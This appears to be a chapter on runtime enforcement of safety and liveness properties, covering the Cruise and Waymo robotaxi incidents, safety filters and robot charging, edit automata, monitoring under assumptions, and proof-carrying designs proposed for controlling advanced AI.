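When an enforcer rejects a command, it substitutes a default command, which is usually to stop. The infusion pump's enforcer stops the motor, and the rear car's enforcer brakes. Both designs assume that the default command is safe whenever the enforcer issues it. Two events in San Francisco cast doubt on this assumption. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. In December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis stood still at junctions during a power cut, and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

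### What the Cruise car's software recorded

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing a junction side by side when the Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table follows Exponent's timeline, counted from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

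| Time | What happened | What the software had concluded | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Neither will enter the car's path | drive on |
| −0.25 s | The pedestrian is lying in the car's lane | Something unidentified is in the way | brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | The impact was on the side of the car | stop, then pull over |
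| 1.78 s | The car stops on top of the pedestrian | This is not an acceptable place to stop | pull over |
| 5.8 s | The car has been dragging the pedestrian at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) | One wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | | |

The car moved off again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, and Exponent traced this to two errors. The software works out where an impact occurred from where it last tracked the object. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It then ordered an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop it would have ordered after a frontal impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software's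 map mislabelled the edge of that lane. If the software had classified the impact correctly or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The rule that the software followed was roughly

`□(side impact recorded, and not yet in the outermost lane → pull over)`

The car's record satisfies this rule. A checker that compared the command with the software's own conclusions would have allowed the command, because the error was in those conclusions. The two water tanks with faulty sensors failed in a similar way, but their records were identical, so no checker could have told them apart. The Cruise car's record did contain the missing fact. Exponent reports that a left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest.

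A cruder rule would have worked better, one that kept the car still after it hit anything other than a vehicle until a person gave it permission to move. This rule doesn't depend on the side of the impact or on the map. The software had already detected a collision, and after a collision it assumed that any object was a person unless it was a vehicle or something equally large. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends a brief wait of this kind. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over.

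The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because it detected that its wheels were not turning as they should. This check compared the car's motion with a model, like the model monitors derived from proofs about two cars. Koopman notes that without it, the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet (30 m). But the check took four seconds to trigger, and the car took another three to stop.

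A "minimal risk condition" is the state that a driverless car should reach after a fault or a crash. Koopman objects that the industry standard requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it. He also suggests that Cruise's engineers may have favoured the hasty pull-over to clear the road quickly, because the company had drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic.

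Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report has many redactions. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. He disputes their emphasis on how hard the first impact was to avoid, because Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked when the pedestrian landed in its lane. There is little dispute about the second movement. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software in 950 vehicles, states that the car would have remained stationary with the corrected version.

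California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, closed its own investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### What happened during the power cut

According to Fortune (2025), a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Videos showed Waymo cars stopping at junctions, some in the middle, while other drivers swerved around them.

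Nothing in the cars had broken. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits for an answer. The infusion pump's tickets worked on the same principle, allowing the pump to run only while it had recent permission. However, a car that waits at a junction obstructs other people, whereas a patient can usually wait for a painkiller.

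At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the normal number, and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion.

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which lists three emergencies that Waymo cars obstructed:

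- At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get through.
- At 5:14 pm, an ambulance set out for a call and met a disabled Waymo car on the way, which made it 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 pm, a Waymo car blocked the street in front of a fire crew. A dispatcher phoned the company and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline that afternoon and evening, totaling over two and a half hours. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending a fleet doesn't clear the road at once, because the cars still have to park or drive back to a depot.

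Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative spoke in January 2026 of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The SFMTA concedes that its records cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. It also believes the records undercount the problem, because staff were too busy to write everything down.

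### Why the answers came late

Waiting for permission is harmless if permission comes quickly, and normally it does. The delay depends on how many cars ask at once. Let N be the number of cars, m the number of remote operators, s the time an operator spends on each request, and Z the time a car drives between requests. When all the operators are busy, they answer m/s requests a minute, so each car gets one answer every N·s/m minutes. It spends Z minutes of that time driving, and the rest waiting:

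`W = N·s/m − Z`

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the company employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 are on duty and serve only the 829 cars in the affected area, and each request takes half a minute. The operators can then answer each car once every 5.9 minutes. If the cars drive for 10 minutes between requests, the operators keep up easily. If the traffic lights are out at every junction and each car sends a request after 1 minute of driving, it waits 4.9 minutes each time. If the operators also need 2 minutes per request because the streets are chaotic, the wait is about 23 minutes.

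Apart from the numbers of cars and operators, these figures are invented, but they show how a system that normally works can fail within an hour. The cars all send requests for help at the same time and for the same reason. A checker in a single car has no record of how many others are waiting, so it cannot predict how long its default command will stay in effect.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This increases Z in the formula. It also means that cars cross more dark junctions without sending a request, so the company has accepted a little more risk at each crossing in exchange for fewer blocked streets.

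### Three requirements at one junction

A car at a dark junction has to meet requirements that can conflict:

| Requirement | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter an unsafe gap in the traffic | `□(enter → gap is safe)` | safety |
| Eventually clear the junction | `◇ clear` | liveness |
| Clear it within 60 seconds of arriving | `◇[0,60] clear` | safety, with a deadline |

A car that waits forever never enters an unsafe gap. After 40 minutes, a monitor for "eventually clear" would still have reported "undecided" for the car in front of the ambulance, but a monitor for the deadline would have reported a violation after one minute.

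California's regulator uses such a time limit, counting a "stoppage event" when a car stops for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. A checker with a clock can decide whether the stop lasted 120 seconds. It is harder to determine whether the car needed help, because that depends on what would have happened without help. Waymo objects that nobody can be sure of this in every case without an expert review of the stop.

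The deadline lets a checker detect violations, but it can leave the car with no acceptable command. Suppose a car has been waiting for 55 seconds with its front in the junction. It needs 5 seconds to cross and is allowed to enter only gaps of at least 7 seconds. Cars on the other road are leaving gaps of 4 seconds, and another car has stopped close behind.

| Command | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Drive on | The car enters an unsafe gap |
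| Wait | The car can no longer clear the junction by 60 seconds |
| Reverse | The car hits the one behind |

No requirement has been broken yet, but every available command now leads to a violation. The pacemaker's incompatible timing rules created the same kind of state. An enforcer could sometimes avoid this state by making the car take the first gap that is long enough, or by not letting it edge into the junction. But if no such gap appears for a whole minute, the car cannot meet both the gap rule and the deadline, and the conflict exists from the moment the car arrives.

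Somebody therefore has to rank the requirements in advance, as the F-16's engineers did. For a single car, the gap rule should clearly come first, because a collision at a junction can kill someone and a delay usually doesn't. The ranking is harder to defend when hundreds of cars apply it at once and one of them is blocking an ambulance.

### How a safety filter can leave a robot stuck

A robot can also get stuck when nothing has failed, nobody is late with an answer and a safe route exists. This can happen with a safety filter, an enforcer that changes each command to a moving machine only as much as safety requires. Engineers have flown one type, based on control barrier functions, on a research F-16. Making the smallest change keeps each command close to the one the controller issued, but it can also stop the machine from ever reaching its goal.

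For example, a robot's goal is 4 m behind the middle of a wall 10 m long. Let d be the robot's distance from the wall, and y its sideways distance from the point directly opposite the goal. The controller always steers straight for the goal, at a speed proportional to the distance. It therefore asks for a speed of 0.25(d + 4) metres per second towards the wall and 0.25y sideways. The filter limits the speed towards the wall to 0.5d, which falls to zero as the robot gets close, and leaves the sideways speed alone. If the robot starts with d = 4 and y = 3, its position after t seconds is

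`d = 4·e^(−0.5t)  and  y = 3·e^(−0.25t)`

After 20 seconds, the robot is less than a millimetre from the wall and 2 cm from the point opposite the goal, and it has almost stopped. The filter has kept it from hitting the wall. The robot started only 2 m from one end of the wall, but moved away from that end because the controller was steering towards the goal. To get round the wall, it would have to move away from the goal for a while. The controller never commands that, and the filter only removes the unsafe part of the controller's commands.

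The filter cannot detect this failure by testing each command for safety, because every command passes. A route planner that accounts for the whole wall would avoid the failure, as would a rule that detects a lack of progress and tries another direction. Such a rule needs a time limit because a slow robot and a stuck one look alike at first.

Several machines can block each other in a similar way. Suppose four cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment, and each must give way to the car on its right. Every car then waits for another. Among human drivers, one waves another through or edges forward. Four cars running identical programs may keep waiting, or may all edge forward together and stop again.

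In a commentary for Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, Smith noted that some of the robotaxis stranded in December were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. The jams show that one car may be unable to leave until another waiting car moves. They are not evidence that safety filters caused the stoppages, since Waymo blames the delays on the backlog of requests.

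### Is stopping still the best default?

The strongest reason to stop is that stopping requires so little information. The Cruise car needed only working brakes to stay where it was. To pull over safely, it had to detect correctly where the impact had occurred, where the edge of the lane was and whether anybody was underneath, and it got all three wrong. Staying still was not harmless either, because the car came to rest with a tyre on at least one of the pedestrian's legs. But when rescuers arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed her.

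A stop is also easy to reverse, unlike a collision, which can't be undone. Most of Waymo's long stops ended with the car driving on. And stopping gives people time to look at the situation, if someone is available.

The main objection to stopping is how long it can last. A ten-second stop does almost no harm, but a 40-minute stop can lead to a death, and a car in the road delays everyone behind it. One transit vehicle lost 41 minutes in December. A stopped car also uses energy. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge while idling in the crowds on 4 July 2026. They could no longer carry out a command to move, and they blocked traffic for hours.

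Stopping is therefore a good first command when the car's picture of its surroundings may be wrong, but it needs a time limit and a backup plan. The backup is usually a person, such as a remote operator, a recovery crew or a firefighter who takes the wheel. Each of these can fail too. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for emergency workers had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). At a city hearing on the December power cut, officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

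The company can also keep the cars off the road. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company paused it again on 23 November, this time before the next storms arrived and with no end date. On 17 November, before either pause, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reported an order that took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones.

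Taking robotaxis off the road prevents them from blocking it, but people who depend on the service lose it when they may need it most. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping the cars away from major events could help in the short term but was not a permanent solution, because hospital staff and night-shift cleaners still have to travel. Lurie asked the state for new standards, including a working override and proof that the cars can cope with large incidents. The SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, and to make companies test those plans in exercises with the city, on the road if necessary.

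## A robot that must keep returning to its charger

A driverless car at a junction must eventually clear it, but the car also has safety requirements that a checker can enforce. Some machines have an essential requirement with no safety part. For example, a battery-powered robot that patrols a warehouse must return to its charger again and again.

Suppose the record shows, at each clock tick, whether the robot is docked at its charger. The robot must be docked at infinitely many ticks, written `□◇ docked`. Real robots wear out, so "infinitely many" is an idealisation. It means that the robot returns from every trip, however long it stays in service.

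### Why no record gives a verdict

A runtime checker can never reach a verdict on this requirement, just as it can't for "every request is eventually answered". After any finite record, the robot may stay docked forever, which satisfies the requirement, or stay away forever, which violates it. The checker therefore can't confirm the requirement after a thousand dockings or refute it after an absence of three weeks.

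In this case both the property and its complement are liveness properties. Such properties have "zero monitoring information", an established term that Henzinger and Saraç use in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*.

An enforcer could order the robot home at any time, but the requirement doesn't specify when. The robot loses working time if the order comes too early and runs out of battery on the way if it comes too late. An engineer can set a deadline, rely on the battery's limits, hold commands back until they are certain to end at the charger, or prove in advance that the controller always brings the robot back.

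### Setting a deadline

The rule "never away for more than two hours" is a safety property, like the valve's 60-second deadline. It is stricter than the original requirement that the robot keep returning to its charger. A robot whose trips last one hour, then two, then three, and so on, always comes back but eventually misses every fixed deadline.

A more ordinary robot can also miss the deadline without harm. Suppose a robot with a 100 watt-hour (Wh) battery waits beside a locked door for three hours, drawing 5 W. It uses only 15 Wh, so a two-hour deadline would make it return to its charger unnecessarily.

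The same deadline can also be too lax. If the robot draws 200 W hauling heavy loads, its battery lasts half an hour, and the monitor reports a violation an hour and a half after the robot stops in an aisle. To be safe, the engineer has to choose a deadline short enough for the fastest possible discharge, which makes it even stricter for a robot using little power.

An enforcer must also allow time for the journey. If the robot needs up to 10 minutes to reach its charger, the enforcer must order it back after 1 hour and 50 minutes at the latest.

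### Using the battery as the clock

The battery itself can impose a deadline for returning to the charger. Suppose the robot has a 100 Wh battery and, while away, uses at least 50 W until the battery is flat. The battery then lasts at most two hours away from the charger. If an enforcer also ensures that the battery never runs flat away from the charger, the robot must return within two hours.

This argument derives the liveness property from a safety property, "the battery never runs flat while the robot is away", and an assumption about the machine's minimum power use. The enforcer only has to enforce the safety property. The robot at the locked door violates the assumption because it uses only 5 W. The argument still holds if the minimum is lowered to 5 W, but the longest possible trip becomes 20 hours.

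If the robot has a solar panel that covers its consumption, it could stay away from the charger forever. That would violate `□◇ docked`, though the owner may not mind if charging was the only reason to return.

To keep the battery from running flat, the enforcer needs an upper limit on power use as well. For example, a drone uses 200 W in flight and travels at 10 m/s. From 3 km away, the flight home takes 300 seconds and uses about 16.7 Wh. In general, let E be the remaining energy, d the distance to the charger, v the speed, p the power and R a reserve. The enforcer lets the drone continue its task only while

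`E ≥ p·d/v + R`

and otherwise orders it home. If checks come τ apart, the drone may fly directly away from the charger in between. That uses pτ and adds another pτ to the cost of the return, so the reserve must include 2pτ. For checks one second apart, this is only about 0.1 Wh.

The rest of the reserve has to cover errors in the model. Suppose it is 10 Wh, so a drone 3 km away turns back with 26.7 Wh left. The table shows what happens if the drone meets a headwind while keeping the same airspeed and power.

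| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Energy needed to get home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 m/s | 16.7 Wh | lands with 10 Wh left |
| 3 m/s | 7 m/s | 23.8 Wh | lands with 2.9 Wh left |
| 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 33.3 Wh | comes down 600 m short |
| 10 m/s | 0 | no amount is enough | never gets any closer |

An old battery can cause the same failure in still air. Suppose the battery now holds only 80 Wh when full, but the gauge still subtracts the energy used from 100 Wh. When the gauge shows 26.7 Wh, the battery really contains 6.7 Wh. That is enough for two minutes of flight, so the drone comes down 1.8 km short.

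The guarantee therefore depends on several facts that the record of commands does not contain:

- The drone's power use and its speed over the ground stay within the limits that the reserve allows for.
- The gauge is accurate, or the engineer knows its largest error.
- The route home is open and no longer than the enforcer's estimate.
- The charger works, is where the map shows it, and is free when the drone arrives.
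- The drone carries out the command to return.

### Seven robots on a testbed

Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, built an enforcer of this kind and tested it on real robots. It is a safety filter based on control barrier functions. If û is the command that the task calls for, the filter chooses the command u that solves

`minimise ‖u − û‖²  subject to  E_min ≤ E ≤ E_chg`

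where E_min is the lowest permitted battery level and E_chg is the level of a charged battery.

The difficulty is that a steering command has no immediate effect on the battery level. It changes where the robot goes, and the robot's position determines whether the battery charges or discharges. A limit on E alone therefore places no restriction on the current command. Notomista and Egerstedt solve this with two functions:

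`h₁ = (E_chg − E)(E − E_min)`

`h₂ = (rate of change of h₁) + γ·h₁`

h₁ is positive while the battery level is between its limits. Keeping h₂ at zero or above prevents h₁ from falling faster than the rate γh₁, so the closer the battery level is to a limit, the more slowly it must approach that limit. The rate of change of h₂ does depend on the steering command, so the filter can act by restricting that command. The robot works freely while it has plenty of energy and turns towards a charger as the level nears E_min.

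In the model, the battery always discharges as fast as it would with the motors at full power. A real robot discharges more slowly, so the model errs safely by underestimating the remaining charge. This assumption also means that the modelled battery drains whenever the robot is away from a charger, so the robot must return to one to stay within the energy limit.

The energy limit alone would let a robot leave the charger after a brief top-up, so Notomista and Egerstedt added a second, softer rule that keeps it there until the battery is full. With this rule, a single simulated robot exploring an area visited the charger less often and deviated less from its task overall.

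The hardware test used seven small wheeled robots in an area of 4.5 by 3.5 m, with wireless chargers along one edge. The robots had to spread out so that each watched the part of the floor nearest to it. The measured battery levels of all seven stayed between the two limits. Coverage was worse than it would have been without energy limits, because each departure for the charger disturbed the good arrangement that the robots would otherwise have settled into and kept.

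No robot in that test was ever more than 6 m from a charger, so the trip back was short and simple. The method could be harder to apply in a large building. It represents the chargers as a field that is strongest at each charger and weakens with distance. In the filter's equations, the steering command is multiplied by the slope of this field. Where the field is flat, no command affects the energy constraint, so the filter cannot steer the robot to a charger. The engineer has to shape the field so that it rises towards a charger from everywhere the robot might go. If the field rises towards a charger on the other side of a wall, the robot may drive up to the wall and stay there until its battery runs out.

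### When the charger is occupied

A robot that reaches its charger in time may find another robot on it. *The Persistent Robot Charging Problem for Long-Duration Autonomy* (2024) notes that other recent work on planning drones' routes assumed there would be enough charging stations, and instead looks for a schedule that needs as few chargers as possible.

Suppose two of the drones described above arrive together, each with its 10 Wh reserve, and a charge takes 30 minutes. If hovering also uses 200 W, the second drone can wait in the air for only 3 minutes. It must either land and wait or have come back much earlier. A full battery provides 30 minutes of flight, so one charger can keep at most two such drones working without idle time on the ground.

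In *meSch* (2024), Naveed, Dang and colleagues present a scheduler that brings robots back to a single charger one at a time. It works even if the robots all start together and discharge at different rates, and even if the charger moves and its position is uncertain. They show that every robot can keep recharging under certain assumptions about the robots, and they tested the scheduler in simulation and on hardware. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) describes a simulation in which four drones shared a charger on a moving rover in a 10 by 10 m area. The drones kept the required gap between visits and did not collide.

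A scheduler needs the energy levels of all the robots, so a checker with only one robot's record cannot do the scheduling. Some robots also have to stop work with energy to spare because their turn at the charger has come.

### Holding commands back until the robot docks

An enforcer could also block a trip until it has confirmed that the trip will end at the charger. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that this approach can enforce some liveness properties of software. Its enforcers, called edit automata, can suppress actions that a program attempts and insert others. An edit automaton can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them all once the series is acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction.

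Traces may be finite, as in Schneider's work on halting enforcers, so a property must also specify which finite traces are acceptable. For the robot, let a trace be acceptable if it is empty, if it is finite and ends in a dock command, or if it is infinite and contains infinitely many dock commands.

Ligatti and colleagues call P an infinite renewal property, or simply a renewal property, if

`∀σ ∈ S^ω: σ ∈ P ⇔ σ_i ∈ P for infinitely many i`

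where σ_i is again the first i events of σ. An infinite trace must be acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. The robot's property meets this definition because each dock command completes another acceptable beginning.

Their theorem is that an edit automaton can enforce P if three conditions hold:

1. P is a renewal property.
2. The empty trace satisfies P.
3. A program can decide whether any given finite trace satisfies P.

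Enforcing a property here again requires the enforcer to be sound and transparent. The proof gives a simple procedure in which the enforcer holds each command, tests whether the commands already released plus those held would be acceptable, and releases the held commands if so.

| Command from the controller | Commands held afterwards | Commands released |
|---|---|---|
| leave | leave | none |
| go to aisle 4 | leave, go to aisle 4 | none |
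| dock | none | leave, go to aisle 4, dock |
| leave | leave | none |
| go to aisle 7 | leave, go to aisle 7 | none |

If the controller never sends another dock command, the enforcer never releases the second trip and the robot stays on its charger. If the controller keeps sending dock commands, the enforcer eventually releases every command. The enforcer doesn't need to predict which will happen.

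The three conditions are sufficient and almost necessary. Ligatti and colleagues found one exception, in which only one acceptable continuation remains and the enforcer can compute it. The enforcer can then produce that continuation without waiting for the program.

Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. But other liveness properties are not. One of the paper's examples concerns programs that open and close several resources, and it carries over to two robots. Suppose every robot that leaves must eventually dock, and the commands run as follows:

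`A leaves, B leaves, A docks, A leaves, B docks, B leaves, A docks, …`

Every trip ends, so the infinite trace is acceptable. But the robots are never both home after the first command, so no later finite beginning is acceptable. An enforcer that waited for both to be home would hold the commands forever. Giving each robot its own enforcer avoids this, but may change the order in which the two robots' commands come out.

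### Why a physical machine can seldom wait

The procedure in the table works only if the controller can issue all the commands for a trip without seeing any of their results. Some fleet planners could do this by sending a complete list of waypoints before the robot moves, and a checker could then reject any list that doesn't end at the charger. But a controller that steers by camera needs to see the aisle before it can choose the next command. While the enforcer holds back "leave", the camera shows only the charger, so the controller never gets far enough to issue a dock command.

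Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for software. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send the email. They add that an action may have a different effect if the monitor delays it. Delay normally matters for physical commands. "Cross the corridor now" may be safe when the controller issues it and dangerous ten minutes later.

Khoury and Hallé (2018) make this limit precise in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* by sorting actions according to what an enforcer can do with them. The examples in the table are for a warehouse robot.

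| Can the enforcer block it? | Can the enforcer insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a command to drive to a waypoint |
| no | yes | an extra delay |
| yes | no | a command that needs an operator's secret key |
| no | no | a clock tick or a battery reading |

They generalise the definition of renewal so that an enforcer may hold back only actions it can both block and insert. If the record of a trip includes clock ticks, the enforcer cannot hold back the whole trip, because it cannot block the ticks that occur while the commands wait.

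Even when a planner sends complete routes, the enforcer guarantees only that a dock command follows every departure. The robot may still fail to reach the charger if, for example, a pallet is blocking the aisle.

### Proving the controller correct in advance

A proof can cover infinite runs, which nobody could observe in full. If a model of the robot and its controller has finitely many states, a run can avoid the charger forever only by repeating a loop that contains no docked state. A model checker can therefore remove the docked states and search the rest for a loop that the robot could reach. If there is none, the robot always returns to the charger.

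For example, suppose the model's states are "docked", "patrolling", "returning" and "waiting at a door", each combined with a battery level. The level falls with every step of a patrol, and the controller sends the robot back at 30%, so patrolling cannot go on forever. But if the model leaves out the little energy used while waiting, the robot can stay in "waiting at a door" indefinitely, and the model checker reports that loop. The engineer can give the robot another route to the charger or add an assumption that the door eventually opens. That assumption is also a liveness property, about the building instead of the robot, so no monitor can refute it.

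*What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) points out that model checking is usually done at the design stage and has limits that prevent its use on many large systems. The engineer also needs access to the controller's program and has to repeat the proof whenever the program changes. If the controller is a large neural network, the proof may be infeasible.

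*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does only part of the work in advance. It uses a map of the possible moves to compute a compact description of many strategies that would satisfy the requirement. A learned controller assigns a probability to each possible move, and while the robot runs, a "shield" uses the description to increase the probabilities of moves that make progress towards the required places. The operator can change the strength of this adjustment at any time, for example by raising it when the battery is low.

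Using the shield requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how the controller works. In simulations of a robot on a grid, the shield's strength setting determined how often the robot visited the required cells. A low setting left the robot freer to collect rewards elsewhere. Anand and colleagues prove that the loss of reward can be made as small as the operator likes if the robot can get from any state where the requirement is achievable to any other such state.

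Meeting a liveness property in this way may not protect the battery. Suppose a robot that chooses its moves at random has at least a 10% chance of reaching the charger in every 10 minutes. The chance that it stays away for n such periods is at most `0.9^n`, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the battery lasted forever, the robot would keep returning with probability 1. But the chance of an absence longer than two hours, which would drain a two-hour battery, could be as high as 28%, so the robot still needs an energy limit.

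### What a monitor can assume

Knowledge of the machine can also help a monitor that cannot intervene, as in the jammed valve example. Henzinger and Saraç define monitorability under an assumption A, the set of traces that can really occur. Their definition is the usual strict one, except that only traces in A count.

If we assume that a robot whose battery runs flat away from the charger never docks again, then a robot with a flat battery in an aisle is certain to violate `□◇ docked`, so the property becomes monitorable. But the monitor would still miss a solar-powered robot that kept its charge and never returned to the charger.

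Suppose also, as before, that the robot uses at least 50 W whenever it is away and its battery has charge. If it ever fails to return, its battery runs flat within two hours of its last departure. Under the two assumptions, every violation therefore produces a bad prefix, so `□◇ docked` is a safety property and the monitor detects every violation.

Henzinger and Saraç also prove that every property becomes a safety property under some liveness assumption. Their construction excludes every trace that violates the property without producing a bad prefix. For `□◇ docked`, every violating trace is of this kind, so the resulting assumption is `□◇ docked` itself, and the monitor has nothing left to check. The engineer needs an assumption supported by independent evidence, such as a measurement of the robot's minimum power use.

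The property "there is always eventually another clock tick" has the same form as the robot's requirement. It becomes a safety property, as in the pacemaker example, if every trace that can occur is infinite and has infinitely many ticks. Basin and colleagues add that it is no longer a safety property if finite traces also count and a non-empty finite trace is acceptable only when it ends in a tick. A trace that ends in a command then violates the property, but satisfies it once the next tick is added. It is reasonable to assume that time advances because the clock doesn't depend on the robot, but that reason doesn't justify assuming that the robot keeps docking.

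A stronger assumption can also make monitoring harder. For example, a robot may be required never to hit a shelf and eventually to stay docked for good. This requirement is monitorable because a collision would produce the verdict "violated". If the engineer assumes that collisions never happen, that verdict is no longer possible, and no finite record can settle whether the robot eventually stays docked for good. However, a safety property remains one under any stronger assumption.

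A monitor should also check its assumptions against the record. After 90 minutes away from the charger at 50 W or more, a 100 Wh battery can have at most 25 Wh left. If the gauge shows 40 Wh, either the gauge is wrong or the robot is using less than the assumed 50 W. The monitor should then report that its assumptions have failed, because neither "satisfied" nor "violated" would be justified. Sometimes the monitor cannot directly read an important quantity, such as the battery level, and has to infer it from other events and their times. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends monitoring with assumptions to such cases.

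## Devices that act only on commands carrying a proof

A proof made in advance can show that a robot always returns to its charger, which no monitor can confirm. But an engineer has to redo the proof whenever the robot's program changes. Some researchers want to move that work to whoever sends the command or the new program. The sender would supply a proof that the command or program is safe, and the device would act on it only after checking the proof.

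In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using devices of this kind to control AI systems more capable than people. They argue that people could use such a system without trusting it, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem. Their "provable contracts" are secure hardware that checks a formal requirement before allowing an action. They would put this hardware in drones, robots, factories, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI. Much of the technology did not exist when they wrote, but they expected AI to make it feasible soon.

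*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) describes a broader family of designs, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. The evidence may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computing time.

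The paper uses "safety" more loosely than Alpern and Schneider do, as a footnote notes. The specification for a household robot, for example, includes cleaning rooms and fetching things as well as never harming anyone. Without deadlines, these chores are liveness properties.

### What the proposals promise for physical devices

The two papers mention many devices. The last column of this table adds what each one would have to know.

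| Device | Proposed guarantee | What the device must know |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Opens only for the correct key | The key |
| AI chip | Stops when its supply of authorisation tokens ends | The tokens and the time |
| DNA synthesiser | Cannot make certain pathogens | The requested sequence and a list |
| AI chip | Runs only in permitted places | Its true position |
| Aircraft | Refuses to fly into buildings | Its position, a map and how it flies |
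| Drone | Does not fly without a proof of safety | How it flies, and everything it might hit or harm |

The first three guarantees are command properties. A checker can enforce them with a stored list or a clock, and the sender doesn't need to attach a proof to each command. The expiring tokens work like the infusion pump's tickets. In these devices, proof instead shows that the checker's own software and circuits contain no design errors.

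The other three depend on where the device is or what happens around it. A DNA synthesiser joins this group if it must do more than compare sequences with a list. That comparison is easy, but no list includes harmful sequences that nobody has identified yet. Tegmark and Omohundro also imagine a biochemical design system that produces only designs proven safe for humans.

### How proof-carrying code works

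The mechanism comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. It lets a computer run a program from a stranger without trusting the stranger or watching the program as it runs:

1. The computer's owner chooses a policy, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory".
2. The computer works out a formula from the program and the policy. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy on every input.
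3. The sender supplies a proof of the formula.
4. The computer checks that every line of the proof follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. If so, it runs the program.

The computer derives the formula itself, so a sender cannot substitute a proof about a different program or a weaker policy. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula changes too, and the old proof usually fails. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

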